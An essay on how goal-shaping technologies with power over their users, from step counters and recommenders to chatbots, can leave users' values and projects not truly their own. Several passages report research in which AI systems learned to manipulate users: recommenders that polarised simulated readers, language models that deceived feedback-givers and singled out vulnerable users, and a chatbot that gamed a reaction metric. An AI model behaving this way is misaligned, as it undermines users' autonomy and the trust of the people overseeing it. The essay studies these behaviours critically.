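# When a technology has power over its user: how it can make the user's values and projects inauthentic

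## The claim and the terms it uses

Technologies change what people do, and some also change what people want. A body of philosophical work asks whether a goal that someone has picked up from a device, a news feed or a chatbot is still their own. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, gives the example of a relative who had planned a long trip through Europe with two old friends, John and Shelley, and was looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners. John and Shelley wore Fitbits, wrist devices that count steps. They would not go to the opera because it offered too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met the day's target. Nguyen guesses that neither ever consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

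Nguyen's main complaint is that ready-made measures of this kind fit particular lives badly. He is undecided whether they also harm autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself. Owens (2019), writing in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, is less hesitant: wearables that subject their users to medical and consumerist norms risk undermining autonomous deliberation. The claim at issue here is broader than either. It covers any goal-shaping system, meaning a technology whose operation changes what its users want, by design or as a side effect, and it adds a point about unequal power:

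1. A goal-shaping system changes some of its user's goals.
2. The system has power over the user that the user cannot match.
3. Goals that take shape in this way can fail the conditions that make a goal the user's own.
4. So the user can end up alienated from their values and projects.

The last two steps use the word "can", so someone who accepts the whole argument knows only that a certain harm is possible, not whether John and Shelley have suffered it. A critic could also accept steps 1 and 3 but ask why the argument needs step 2. If manipulation spoils a value, it presumably does so even when the manipulator is the weaker party.

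### The terms

"Goals" in the argument covers both values and projects. A value is a lasting standard by which a person judges what matters. Someone who judges whether a day went well by the number of steps they took holds a value, whereas wanting a walk after lunch is a passing preference. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude, draws much the same distinction between shallow preferences that operate in particular instances and deeper principles that hold across situations. The claim leaves out passing preferences because products change them constantly, as when a service makes someone want to hear a certain song, and including them would make the claim too broad.

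A project is a long-term undertaking, such as a career in law or raising a child, that organises a person's choices and gives them reasons to act. Projects need commitment. Brown (2026) observes in *Recommended Selves* that a person who decided anew every week who to become would probably not seem authentic to anyone. Values and projects can change separately. For example, a runner may still value health as much as ever while her training gradually shifts towards climbing an app's leaderboard.

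An authentic value or project is one that is the person's own, but "the person's own" is hard to define. In one sense, every motive belongs to whoever acts on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authenticity* (2014) sets that sense aside and describes authentic people as acting on motives that also express who they really are. Some critics object that this presupposes a "true self", which they doubt exists. The claim doesn't require one, because two families of accounts explain authenticity without assuming a fixed inner core. In the first, a value's authenticity depends on whether the person, as they now are, endorses it, and in the second, on whether it arose by a process that the person controlled or would accept on learning of it. Brown also grants that people partly create the selves they are then true to.

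Alienation is a person's estrangement from a value or project, whether they feel it now or would discover it on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alienation* describes the general idea as a problematic separation between things that belong together. In its example, an architect named Daniela can be indifferent to the constitutional relationship between Niue and New Zealand without any problem, but something would have gone wrong if she grew indifferent to architecture, her lifelong vocation. The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, whose account the entry discusses, says alienation consists in failing to experience one's actions and projects as one's own.

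The same entry distinguishes subjective alienation, which a person feels, from objective alienation, which exists whatever the person feels. Nothing in Nguyen's story of the holiday suggests that John and Shelley felt estranged from anything, so the claim covers them only if it includes alienation they don't currently feel. It does, but it doesn't extend to objective alienation in the full sense, because whether they are alienated depends on their own reflection and not on a theory of what human beings essentially need. On reflection, Shelley might find that the step target she lives by is foreign to her, or that she has drifted away from a love of opera that was her own.

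One party has power over another when it can substantially affect the other's interests, options, beliefs or desires. A power asymmetry exists when one party has much more of this power than the other has in return. Brown and several other philosophers of technology count control over what users see on a platform as a form of social power. A user has some power too, since she can complain or leave, but if she leaves, the platform loses only one user among millions, while its choices may determine what she sees for several hours a day.

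### Three things that resemble inauthenticity

Sharma and colleagues use an example to distinguish several faults. A person consults an AI assistant while deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. If the assistant leads them to believe that the land is degraded scrubland, when it is in fact a forest with endangered species, they hold a false belief, though their values may be unaffected. If they know what the forest is, but unnoticed pressure leads them to think that economic needs should override environmental protection, their value judgement is inauthentic. In a third case, their factual beliefs and values are unaffected, but they are short of time and have the assistant draft a public comment that misstates their position, so the fault is only in their action.

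Deception about facts is therefore a separate fault. As Sharma and colleagues point out, people can judge fully in line with their values while having a heavily distorted picture of the world. One check is to imagine correcting the error. If the person would stop supporting the development after learning about the endangered species, their support rested on a mistake. If they would still support it, any remaining problem is with the value. This check is rough because someone who has believed a falsehood for years may have changed their standards to fit it.

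A sailor who relies on satellite navigation may forget how to steer by the stars. Sharma and colleagues do not count losing a skill like this as disempowerment. They would count it if the person needed the skill to perceive the world accurately, to sense what matters to them, or to act on what matters to them.

A person can also act against values they still hold. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) uses an example from the philosopher Brett Karlan, in which a hiring manager uses an AI filter to cut 250 applicants for a junior job down to five or six. She is committed to treating candidates fairly, but such filters are prone to bias, so her decision may go against that commitment without her knowing it, even though she still holds it.

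The claim calls values and projects inauthentic, but the word can also reasonably be applied to actions and lives. Karlan calls decisions like the manager's inauthentic, and Brown, following Harry Frankfurt, says that an addict who tries and fails to overcome his addiction is failing to be true to himself. In the claim's sense, though, the value this addict fails to live up to is authentic. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning and hates it is in the same position. But someone who has come to think that an evening without scrolling is wasted may hold an inauthentic value.

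### Competence and authenticity

Philosophers commonly treat authenticity as one part of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the conditions of autonomy into competency conditions and authenticity conditions. Competency conditions concern a person's capacities, such as rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions concern whether the desires and values that move the person are their own. Freedom is a separate matter. It concerns the ability to act without constraint, which John and Shelley had as much as any other tourists.

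The division is common but not universal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI, refers to agency alongside competence and authenticity, and notes that there is no consensus definition of autonomy for interactions between people and AI. It also describes causes that damage more than one component. For instance, biased or low-quality information can both distort how people form their beliefs and values and impede their reasoning.

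Buijsman and colleagues apply the two-part division to AI systems that support people's decisions. Deskilling falls under competence. In one study they cite, students reviewing each other's work gave concrete and relevant suggestions with an AI tool's help, and did significantly worse once the researchers took the tool away. Unnoticed shifts in values fall under authenticity, and Buijsman and colleagues consider these more worrying. People can more easily detect a lost competence, sometimes by introspection, and removing the system may be enough to restore it. A changed value is harder to detect, partly because the person may be judging it by the same standard that has changed. It is also harder to repair, because the newer value conflicts with the older one the person is trying to recover.

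The claim about goal-shaping systems concerns authenticity, so it can apply to a user who is well informed, disciplined and very good at reaching the daily target. It can also be true of one value and false of everything else in the person's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy makes a parallel point about addicted smokers, who may be helpless about this one habit but autonomous in general. It adds that basic autonomy, the minimal status of a responsible adult who can speak for themselves, is a barrier to unchecked paternalism. Showing that Shelley's step target is not her own would not give anyone the right to make her other decisions for her.

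### Why change alone is no fault

Nguyen notes that a value often begins with parents, teachers, friends or colleagues. He recalls the friend who talked him into jazz and whose guidance he used until he had his own relationship with the music. Brown makes the same point in his title, which describes people as "recommended selves", formed partly by the advice of others. He imagines a mother whose proud and brash son wants to be an oncologist. She asks how he would feel about breaking bad news to patients several times a month. If he drops the plan, she has changed one of his projects and may well have brought him closer to one that suits him.

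So the fact that something influenced a person's values doesn't show whether those values are authentic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) observes that nobody governs themselves free of influences they did not authorise, and that the task is to say which influences undermine self-government. Philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction do, but disagree about exactly why. The agreed cases still limit any test of authenticity. It can't reject every outside influence, because then nobody would have values of their own, and it can't rely only on whether the person is content, because any brainwashing that worked would pass.

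Sorting influences by whether they come from a human or a machine would be no better. Brown argues that recommender systems, the algorithms that select what a user sees on a platform, can aid self-understanding by prompting users to question their identity. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes influences by how they change a person's views. It argues that many outside influences do so while preserving the person's autonomy, and its model is philosophical inquiry in the Socratic tradition. Recommender systems that keep people engaged by exploiting their momentary desires change their views as a by-product, which tends to undermine people's ownership of those views. The contrast is useful, but an account also has to classify ordinary upbringing, much of which is neither Socratic dialogue nor a bid for attention.

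Consent does not separate authentic values from inauthentic ones either. As Nguyen stresses, people buy Fitbits because they expect the step count to motivate them, and for someone with a weak will that may look like a gain in autonomy. But agreeing to use a step counter is not the same as agreeing to a holiday without opera. Whether the new value is the user's own is also a separate question from whether it is good. Walking more may have done John and Shelley a great deal of good, and people can acquire bad values without any device.

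### The questions in order

Someone who has to judge a case can turn the argument into four questions and take them in this order.

1. **Did the system change the goal?** It may only have served a goal that the user already had. Nguyen describes someone who wants to feel better in their body, adopts a step target, and after a few months asks whether it is working and drops it if it isn't. That person is using the number as a tool. If the goal has not changed, the claim does not apply, although the system may still have misled the user or cost them a skill.

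2. **Does the system have power over the user?** The relevant power may belong to the company that runs it. A clockwork pedometer from a drawer could change someone's goal quite thoroughly, and it would be odd to say that anyone thereby held power over the walker. A case like that falls outside the claim, even if the resulting value turns out to be defective on other grounds.

3. **Is the resulting value or project the user's own?** Answering yes to the first two questions does not answer this one. The mother of the would-be oncologist changes his project and, if he is young, has far more power over him than he has over her, yet the project he ends up with may be entirely his.

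4. **What should be done?** This question comes last because the answer depends on the fault. Accurate information helps a user whom the system has deceived, and does little for one whose standards have shifted. The remedy can also repeat the injury. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI system that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's risks disempowering them, however good the intention, and the same goes for a regulator or a designer who decides on John and Shelley's behalf that they ought to prefer the opera.

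## How a technology comes to change what its user wants

The first question about a case is whether the system changed the user's goal, which it can do even if its designers didn't intend it. Nothing in Nguyen's story suggests that anyone at Fitbit wanted John and Shelley to skip the opera. Even a system that only predicts or supplies what people like can change what they like.

### Predicting a target and moving it

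A weather forecast has no effect on the weather, so a forecaster can become more accurate only by improving the forecasts. A music service that predicts which songs a listener will play can learn more about her taste, but it can also change her taste, because she mostly hears what it chooses for her. If it plays her enough of one genre, her taste may become easy to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts.

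According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, performative predictions occur whenever a prediction concerns people. Some are welcome, as when a doctor learns that a patient will probably develop a disease and prevents it, which makes the prediction false. Researchers also change people's behavior openly and on purpose. Some algorithms learn from human choices by assuming a particular model of how people choose, and in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) the researchers influence people to fit the model.

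A firm whose predictions go out of date usually retrains its model on fresh data. Perdomo and colleagues work out when repeated retraining settles at a "performatively stable" point, where the model correctly predicts the behaviour that results when the firm acts on its predictions. Suppose the music service's model predicts that the listener likes ambient music, and the service plays her little else. After some months she chooses little else herself, and the retrained model predicts this well. Nobody intended that result. The model's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the service didn't change her taste.

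### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how far a firm can move the people who use its system. Take one action open to the firm, such as switching to a different ranking algorithm. For each user, compare the data as they stand with the data as they would be if the firm took that action, and average the difference over all users. The firm's performative power is the largest average it could produce by any action open to it:

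$$P = \sup_{a \in A} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[\, d(x_i, x_i^{a}) \,\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of users and $A$ is the set of actions the firm can take. The data about user $i$ are $x_i$ now and $x_i^{a}$ if the firm takes action $a$, and $d$ measures the distance between them. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over chance, and "sup" denotes the maximum of these averages, or the limit they approach if there is no maximum.

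Suppose a video platform has three viewers and two alternative rankings, and we measure how many hours of political video each viewer watches per week. The first ranking would change the viewers' hours by 2, 1 and 0, an average of 1. The second would change them by 4, 2 and 0, an average of 2. The platform's performative power is then 2 hours, even if it never uses the second ranking. The average does not show that one viewer's hours would change by 4 and another's not at all.

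Hardt and colleagues use the measure to distinguish learning from steering. A firm that learns picks the model that best fits data it has already collected, while a firm that steers picks the model that will do best on the data it will see after deployment, including any changes the model causes. They prove that steering can reduce the firm's losses by at most $4LP$ compared with learning, where $P$ is the firm's performative power and $L$ measures how sharply the loss responds to changes in the data. So a firm with very little performative power gains very little by steering. In their simplified model of a market, a monopoly has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each user, and competition between two firms offering perfect substitutes can reduce the power of both to zero.

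They also derive an empirical figure from a study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, an increase of about 21% over the second slot's average. If the advertisements one person sees don't affect what others click, the firm's performative power over clicks is at least that large.

Performative power measures change in whatever data the investigator chooses, usually data about behaviour. But a person can click on an advertisement because it is at the top of the page without coming to want anything new. To use performative power as evidence that a system changes people's goals, an investigator would need data on what they value, which a log of clicks doesn't contain. Hardt and colleagues add that power and harm are distinct, and that inferring one from the other takes further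 argument.

### Why planning ahead can favour steering

Imagine a news app that chooses articles for a reader over ten sessions. She likes science reporting, and if the app shows her that, it gets 0.5 clicks a session. It could instead show her celebrity gossip. She would click less at first, but after three sessions she would have acquired a taste for it and would click more than she would on science.

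| Strategy | Sessions 1 to 3 | Sessions 4 to 10 | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match her present taste | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 5.0 |
| Steer her towards gossip | 0.3 each | 0.9 each | 7.2 |

A system that looks one step ahead compares 0.5 for matching her taste with 0.3 for steering it, so it matches her taste in every session. A system that plans over all ten sessions compares 5.0 with 7.2 and steers. Planning over five sessions is enough for steering to score higher, by 2.7 to 2.5, while over four sessions matching still scores higher, by 2.0 to 1.8. To steer, the system needs only a record showing that some sequences of articles earn more clicks than others, and no concept of the reader's taste.

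If the designers subtract more than 2.2 clicks from the steering total as a penalty for shifting her taste, the system's choice reverses. This threshold depends on the horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up its reward. Over twenty sessions, steering would earn 16.2 clicks against 10.0 without it, so the penalty would have to exceed 6.2.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) puts this structure into a general model. The Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice, has a single reward function that scores each outcome. The paper's version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, gives the person a "cognitive state" that covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change the person's state, so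 the same outcome can be good by the person's old standards and bad by the new ones.

In their main example, an AI system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. As he is now, Bob would hate this and score the first exposure at minus 100. But the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at plus 100. If the system maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time, then from the third step onwards it gets a higher total by influencing him than by leaving him alone.

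Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences a person if the person's cognitive states develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every best strategy under it influences the person. Suppose there are two possible reward functions, and a person who changes from the first to the second can't change back. Carroll and colleagues prove that if the long-run average reward after the change is higher than any the system could earn without it, then over a long enough horizon the best strategies all involve causing the change. The news app meets this condition, since 0.9 clicks a session after the change is more than 0.5 without it.

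A short horizon is not always better, because it removes some kinds of influence but encourages others, such as clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click now but erodes the reader's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further can account for the lost trust and avoid it. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

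### Side effects and influence the objective rewards

Nora Ammann argues that commercial prediction tends to simplify what people value. A firm that runs a recommender system is under pressure to cut costs and raise profits, and predictable customers are easier to make money from. If the firm can also affect the behaviour it predicts, it will tend to push people towards more predictable tastes, which are often simpler, more uniform or more polarised. As evidence, she cites studies that found a "popularity bias" on recommendation platforms, which makes the recommended content less diverse.

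Ammann expects the same of personal assistants. An assistant has to guess much of what its user wants, and it could guess correctly more often by narrowing his tastes until he always asks for a burger and fries and never tries an unfamiliar dish. This would not require malice. The outcome resembles what Nguyen calls value capture, in which a simplified outside measure comes to dominate reasoning that richer values once guided. Ammann considers such a change illegitimate because the person has so little control over it.

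A researcher who had worked on simulations of the problem replied that most recommenders in use at the time looked only one step ahead. They selected the item the user was most likely to engage with now, which has little to do with long-term predictability. Clickbait may even make people harder to predict later. A system that plans ahead doesn't have to make people more predictable either. If people whose tastes kept changing within a certain range brought in more reward whatever the system did, the system would have an incentive to make people's tastes change in that way.

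The reply also separates accidental side effects from influence that the objective rewards. Television changed what people made and watched, although no television set was optimising for that. Researchers have mostly studied the loss of diversity on platforms as a side effect of this kind. By contrast, the strategy of the news app that plans over ten sessions scores well because it changes the reader. The commenter thought that performative power put too much weight on the choices of profit-seeking firms. Even a well-intentioned developer would have to specify which changes in people's values are acceptable. Nobody knows how to do that correctly, and a system optimised over many steps will tend to exploit the mistakes.

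Ammann accepted much of this. She agreed that prediction alone does not push people towards predictability, and that the pressure comes from using prediction in a commercial setting. She found this only partly reassuring, because keeping AI systems out of that setting would be extremely hard. She also argued that whether an influence is a side effect or is rewarded depends on what one counts as the optimiser. An algorithm may optimise only for the next step, while the company that runs it, or a whole economy that relies on AI, selects for the long-term effect.

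Her point about the boundary is strong, and the news app can illustrate it. Suppose its engineers build two recommenders that both look one step ahead, and one happens to draw readers towards gossip. The engineers run an A/B test, trying each version on a separate group of readers for ten sessions, and keep the version with more clicks. If the gossip version totals 7.2 clicks and the other 5.0, they keep the one that changed its readers, although neither algorithm planned anything and the engineers may never learn why it did better. Hardt and colleagues list A/B testing among the ways a firm can steer.

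Someone judging a case therefore has to look at how the company selects its systems as well as at the algorithm. Whether the objective rewards an influence or merely produces it as a side effect matters most for predicting what is likely to happen next. Better optimisation will tend to strengthen a rewarded influence, whereas a side effect may fade or reverse when the product changes. The distinction matters less for whether the reader's new taste is her own, since an accidental influence can estrange her from science reporting as thoroughly as a planned one.

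### Simulated recommenders, 2021 and 2022

Researchers first demonstrated rewarded influence with simulated users. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define "user tampering" as a recommender's manipulation of a user's opinions as part of a strategy to maximise long-term engagement. By their definition, a system could learn to tamper if it can change the user's preferences and doing so would raise its expected reward. It actually tampers if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

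Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that chose 30 political articles in a row for a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five users differed in how likely they were to click on each kind of article. The "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and 10% for each of the others. Citing research on social media, Kasirzadeh and Evans also made partisan users polarise. When these users saw articles from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a limit of 75%. The recommender learned by trial and error which choices led to the most clicks over the whole series.

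The recommender settled on a strategy with three phases. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the series identifying what they liked. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which polarised them, and in the second half it showed them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and followed the same pattern with users who were not in its training. Centrists were not susceptible to the effect, and the recommender gave them what they already preferred.

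Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this with a simpler system that recommended at random for the first third of the series, then stuck to the source with the best record, and earned similar rewards. A company might therefore lose little by giving up tampering, at least under conditions like those simulated, but training kept producing systems that tampered. Because the researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation, the experiment shows that a learning system can find and use such an effect, but not how strong the effect is in real readers.

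In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared recommenders that planned over different lengths of time. The simulated users' preferences could drift, and users with certain preferences chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The researchers scored each recommender by the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. They called the shifts under random recommendations "natural" and used them to approximate having no recommender. Recommenders penalised for inducing preference shifts had to do well on all three scores.

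| Recommender | Score by preferences at the time | Score by initial preferences | Score by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement and drove users into one narrow region of preferences. Judged by the preferences they started with, its recommendations were worth nothing to them. The recommender that looked one step ahead pushed users the same way, though less strongly, which supports the point that a system can influence users without planning ahead. The penalty worked, but it reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or by about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight.

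They designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they acknowledge that not every real setting will have that property. They also acknowledge that what they call preferences reflects behaviour in the moment and does not capture long-term preferences well. So even if real users behaved like the simulated ones, the result would concern passing preferences and would not show that lasting values change in the same way.

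### Which preferences the system should serve

An instruction to satisfy a user's preferences is incomplete if those preferences can change, because it doesn't specify which version to satisfy. In their 2024 model, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

If the system serves the preferences Bob will have at the end, it has an incentive to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, since he will approve afterwards. Serving his initial preferences protects him if he dislikes conspiracy theories now. But if he already believes them when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him a believer, and restore his belief if he loses it. Serving initial preferences can also change a person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a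 man wants above all to be a poet, and an assistant that serves this ambition talks him into a life he then finds he hates.

The most cautious proposal permits a strategy only if every one of the person's possible reward functions rates it at least as highly as having no system. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) permits some influence but caps both the total shift in a person's preferences and the shift in any single step, with both measured against a baseline. A designer still has to choose the baseline, and the caps limit only the size of a shift, so they apply equally to a shift towards opera and a shift away from it.

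Carroll and colleagues point out that the same influence can look desirable if the story about Bob changes but the mathematics doesn't. Bob might at first hate being shown classical music and then love it after one exposure, with the same scores of minus 100 and plus 100. The formal model can show that a system has an incentive to change someone, but not whether the resulting value is the person's own.

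### Assistants trained on whole conversations

A chatbot that learns from ratings of single replies is roughly like the one-step news app. In 2025 and 2026, researchers increasingly trained assistants on entire conversations, usually with a simulated user. One of the training schemes in *UserRL* (2025) credits each turn with the rewards that come after it, giving less weight to more distant ones. An early reply that scores badly can then be reinforced because later replies score well, and learning to steer the user requires this kind of credit. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the assistant learns to maximise the average rating across all the turns of a conversation. *MIMESIS* (2026) also trains on complete conversations but bases the reward on the task, so the assistant has less to gain from changing the user's tastes, as long as success at the task does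 not depend on them.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that training an assistant over many turns consistently matched or beat single-turn training only when the simulated user was sufficiently human-like. This gives developers a reason to make simulated users realistic. If those users also reproduce people's suggestibility, training could teach the assistant to exploit it and steer their aims, which the assistant couldn't learn from simulated users whose aims never change.

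There is evidence that training can do this. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to get good ratings through manipulation or deception. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else. This targeting would barely show up in an average across all users, which is also a weakness of performative power as a measure.

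The evidence from real users is milder. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot that was trained to attract "Love" reactions and tested on a live service. A moderately trained version raised the rate of these reactions by 9.7% and an aggressively trained one by 28%. The aggressive version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, a sign that it was exploiting the measure. The test shows that a company can get more approval from users by optimising a chatbot for it, but not that the users' values changed, since a warmer chatbot would attract more reactions even if they hadn't.

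*CogManip* (2026) tested how recent models behave when given a goal of this kind from the start. The researchers instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 to steer the user towards a particular option, keep the dialogue going or increase the user's dependence. When told to push the user towards an outcome, DeepSeek-V3.2 used strategies of emotional control that weaken autonomy and resistance. Because the goals came from written instructions, the experiment shows that the model can use these strategies, but not whether training on user ratings would lead it to use them.

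*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a study with human participants, however, provides good evidence against the idea that talking to a chatbot readily changes people's minds. In the study, 266 people discussed controversial topics, some of them with a standard or a personalised chatbot. Their opinions barely shifted, while the chatbot's stated positions moved considerably further towards theirs. Personalisation increased both shifts. But an opinion on a controversial topic is not the same as a standard for judging what matters. The study also covered only a short period, whereas steering the news app's user was not worthwhile until the fifth session, and a habit like John and Shelley's may take months to form. Training an assistant with rewards that stop at the end of a conversation does not reward such slow changes, but a company does reward them if it chooses between versions by how many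 users remain after six months.

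## When influence counts as power over the user

A news feed that draws its reader from science reporting to gossip has influenced her, but it doesn't follow that anyone has power over her. Power is a standing ability to influence someone, and influence can happen without it. The friend who talked Nguyen into jazz changed his taste, and a stranger's remark on a train can change a passenger's career. In *The Bases of Social Power*, the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven restrict the word "power" to potential influence that more or less endures. The stranger has no power over the passenger, since the two will never meet again.

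Someone judging a case has to establish that this ability exists, who has it, how great it is, and what the user can do in return. Performative power measures how much a firm could influence its users, but not their influence over the firm.

### Power over another party

*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) distinguishes "power to" from "power over." "Power to" is the ability to get things done, and one person can gain it without anyone else losing. An image generator gives people who can't draw the power to make an attractive picture. "Power over" is a relation between two parties. Alice has power over Bob if, at a minimum, she can get him to do things he wouldn't otherwise do. A step counter may give Shelley the power to walk more, as she wanted, and also give its maker some power over her. Only "power over" matters to the claim about inauthentic values.

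Lazar describes three ways to exercise power over someone. Suppose Alice wants Bob to hand over his employer's secrets. She can act on his interests directly by breaking his arm. She can change his options by threatening to have his arm broken, so that he can no longer safely stay silent, or by hacking his computer, so that she gets his emails whatever he decides. She can change his beliefs and desires, for example by showing him evidence that disclosure would benefit society.

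Digital technology can influence people through all three channels. A lender's model affects an applicant's interests when it rejects her application. Meta removed an option from its virtual world Horizons when it put a four-foot boundary around each avatar to prevent harassment. Search engines and feeds affect beliefs and desires by selecting what people see. Goal-shaping belongs to this last channel, but the other two can contribute to it. For example, a person whose income depends on an algorithm has a reason to start caring about what it rewards.

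Alice exercises power over Bob even if her evidence is true and he is glad to have it. So finding that a system has power over its user doesn't by itself show that the system does anything wrong. But Lazar thinks power over others always needs justification, and whether it is justified depends on what the powerful use it for, how they use it, and whether they have the authority to use it.

He measures power by its degree, scope and concentration. Degree is the size and reliability of the effects that A can have on B. A lender that can disable a leased car remotely as soon as a payment is late has more power over the driver than one that has to send debt collectors, even if losing the car is the worst that either can do. Scope is the share of B's life that A can affect, and concentration concerns how many people A has such power over.

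A tiny effect on each person can be important when one actor has it on many people. In an evenly divided electorate, someone who could shift each voter by a fraction of one per cent might decide the election while having hardly any power over any one voter. But whether Shelley's values are her own depends on what the system can do to Shelley. If its maker can do the same to a hundred million other people, that is a political worry, but it doesn't make her values any less her own. Anyone judging whether the system has power over a user therefore needs evidence of the degree and scope of its influence on that user, and can't infer them from the size of the company.

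### Power that works by shaping desires

Political scientists once looked for power mainly in open disputes. Lukes (2005), in *Power*, recounts how Robert Dahl tested the theory that a small elite ran American cities. Dahl studied 1950s New Haven decisions on urban renewal, school desegregation and party nominations, and checked whose preferences prevailed. Different groups won on different issues, so he found no ruling elite. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that powerful people can also keep an issue from coming up for decision. When critics pressed them, however, they conceded that if a researcher can observe no conflict, open or covert, the consensus must count as genuine.

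Lukes rejects this concession. One party can have power over another by shaping what the other wants, so that no conflict arises, and he calls this the supreme exercise of power. A researcher using Dahl's method would find nothing to study in John and Shelley's dealings with Fitbit, because they wanted more steps, the device counted them, and nobody objected.

But if an absence of conflict can be a sign of power, an investigator needs a way to recognise when people are content because an arrangement suits them. Lukes discusses Adam Przeworski's view that workers consent to capitalism because they can improve their material position within it, and that mass delusions can't last. Lukes also accepts that people who comply with domination often get something in return. Likewise, the reader of a feed may simply like it. To show that power produced her contentment, an investigator needs evidence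 of what she would have wanted without the feed, and evidence that its operator could have made her wants develop differently.

Lukes originally defined exercising power over someone as affecting them contrary to their interests. That condition is better left out here, because a judge using it would have to decide whether all the walking was good for Shelley before asking whether anyone had power over her. Under Lazar's rough test, which avoids this problem, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under some other agent's effective control.

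A clockwork pedometer may affect its owner substantially, but it fails the test because it can't do anything except count. An engineer who changes a ranking on her employer's orders fails because she is under the employer's control. The employer passes all three parts, whether or not it intended the change in users' tastes. The test is a sufficient condition, so failing it doesn't prove that a party has no power. It also leaves out what B can do to A.

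### Power as the other side of dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson thought it meaningless to call someone powerful without saying over whom. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), he proposed that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A:

$$P_{AB} = D_{BA}$$

B's dependence on A rises with how much she has invested in goals that A can help or hinder. It falls when she has other ways to reach those goals, but less so if those ways are burdensome. Emerson left the exact relationship to empirical research. For illustration, suppose dependence is the importance of the goal divided by the number of comparable sources.

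A documentary maker finds her audience through a video platform. She rates the importance of reaching an audience at 8 out of 10, and only one platform will do. Her dependence on the platform is that rating divided by the number of suitable platforms, which is 8. With four comparable platforms it would be 2, the same as for a hobbyist who rates an audience at 2 and has only one platform. Suppose the platform's need for film-makers is also 8. It has 100,000 of them, so its dependence on her is 0.00008. If the platform is A and the film-maker is B, the difference, $P_{AB} - P_{BA}$, is almost 8, and Emerson calls it A's power advantage.

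The claim about goal-shaping systems requires such an advantage because great power can exist without one. Two friends who depend wholly on each other have great power over each other, but neither has an advantage. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as one-way control, though he notes that others allow it to run both ways. Emerson's version is more useful for judging a case, since users usually have some power and we have to compare it with the system's.

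Emerson also describes how an unequal relation can change the weaker party's values. In his example, a young woman with a strict upbringing badly wants to date, and the man who occasionally takes her out is seeing other women too. When he makes sexual advances, she can either give up on dating and develop career ambitions, which reduces his power over her, or revise her moral values so that complying no longer hurts. Emerson calls the second response "cost reduction" and points out that it leaves her exposed to the man's next demand. The documentary maker is in a similar position if the platform begins to favour one-minute clips, which she despises. She may go on making them resentfully, but it would be more comfortable to decide that good film-making is about brevity.

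Emerson illustrates this process but doesn't measure how often it happens. If he is right, though, dependence can change a person's values even when the stronger party is indifferent to them. The change in values can also increase that dependence. Once Shelley lives by her step count, she is more invested in what the counter supplies, so by Emerson's principle its maker has more power over her than when she bought it.

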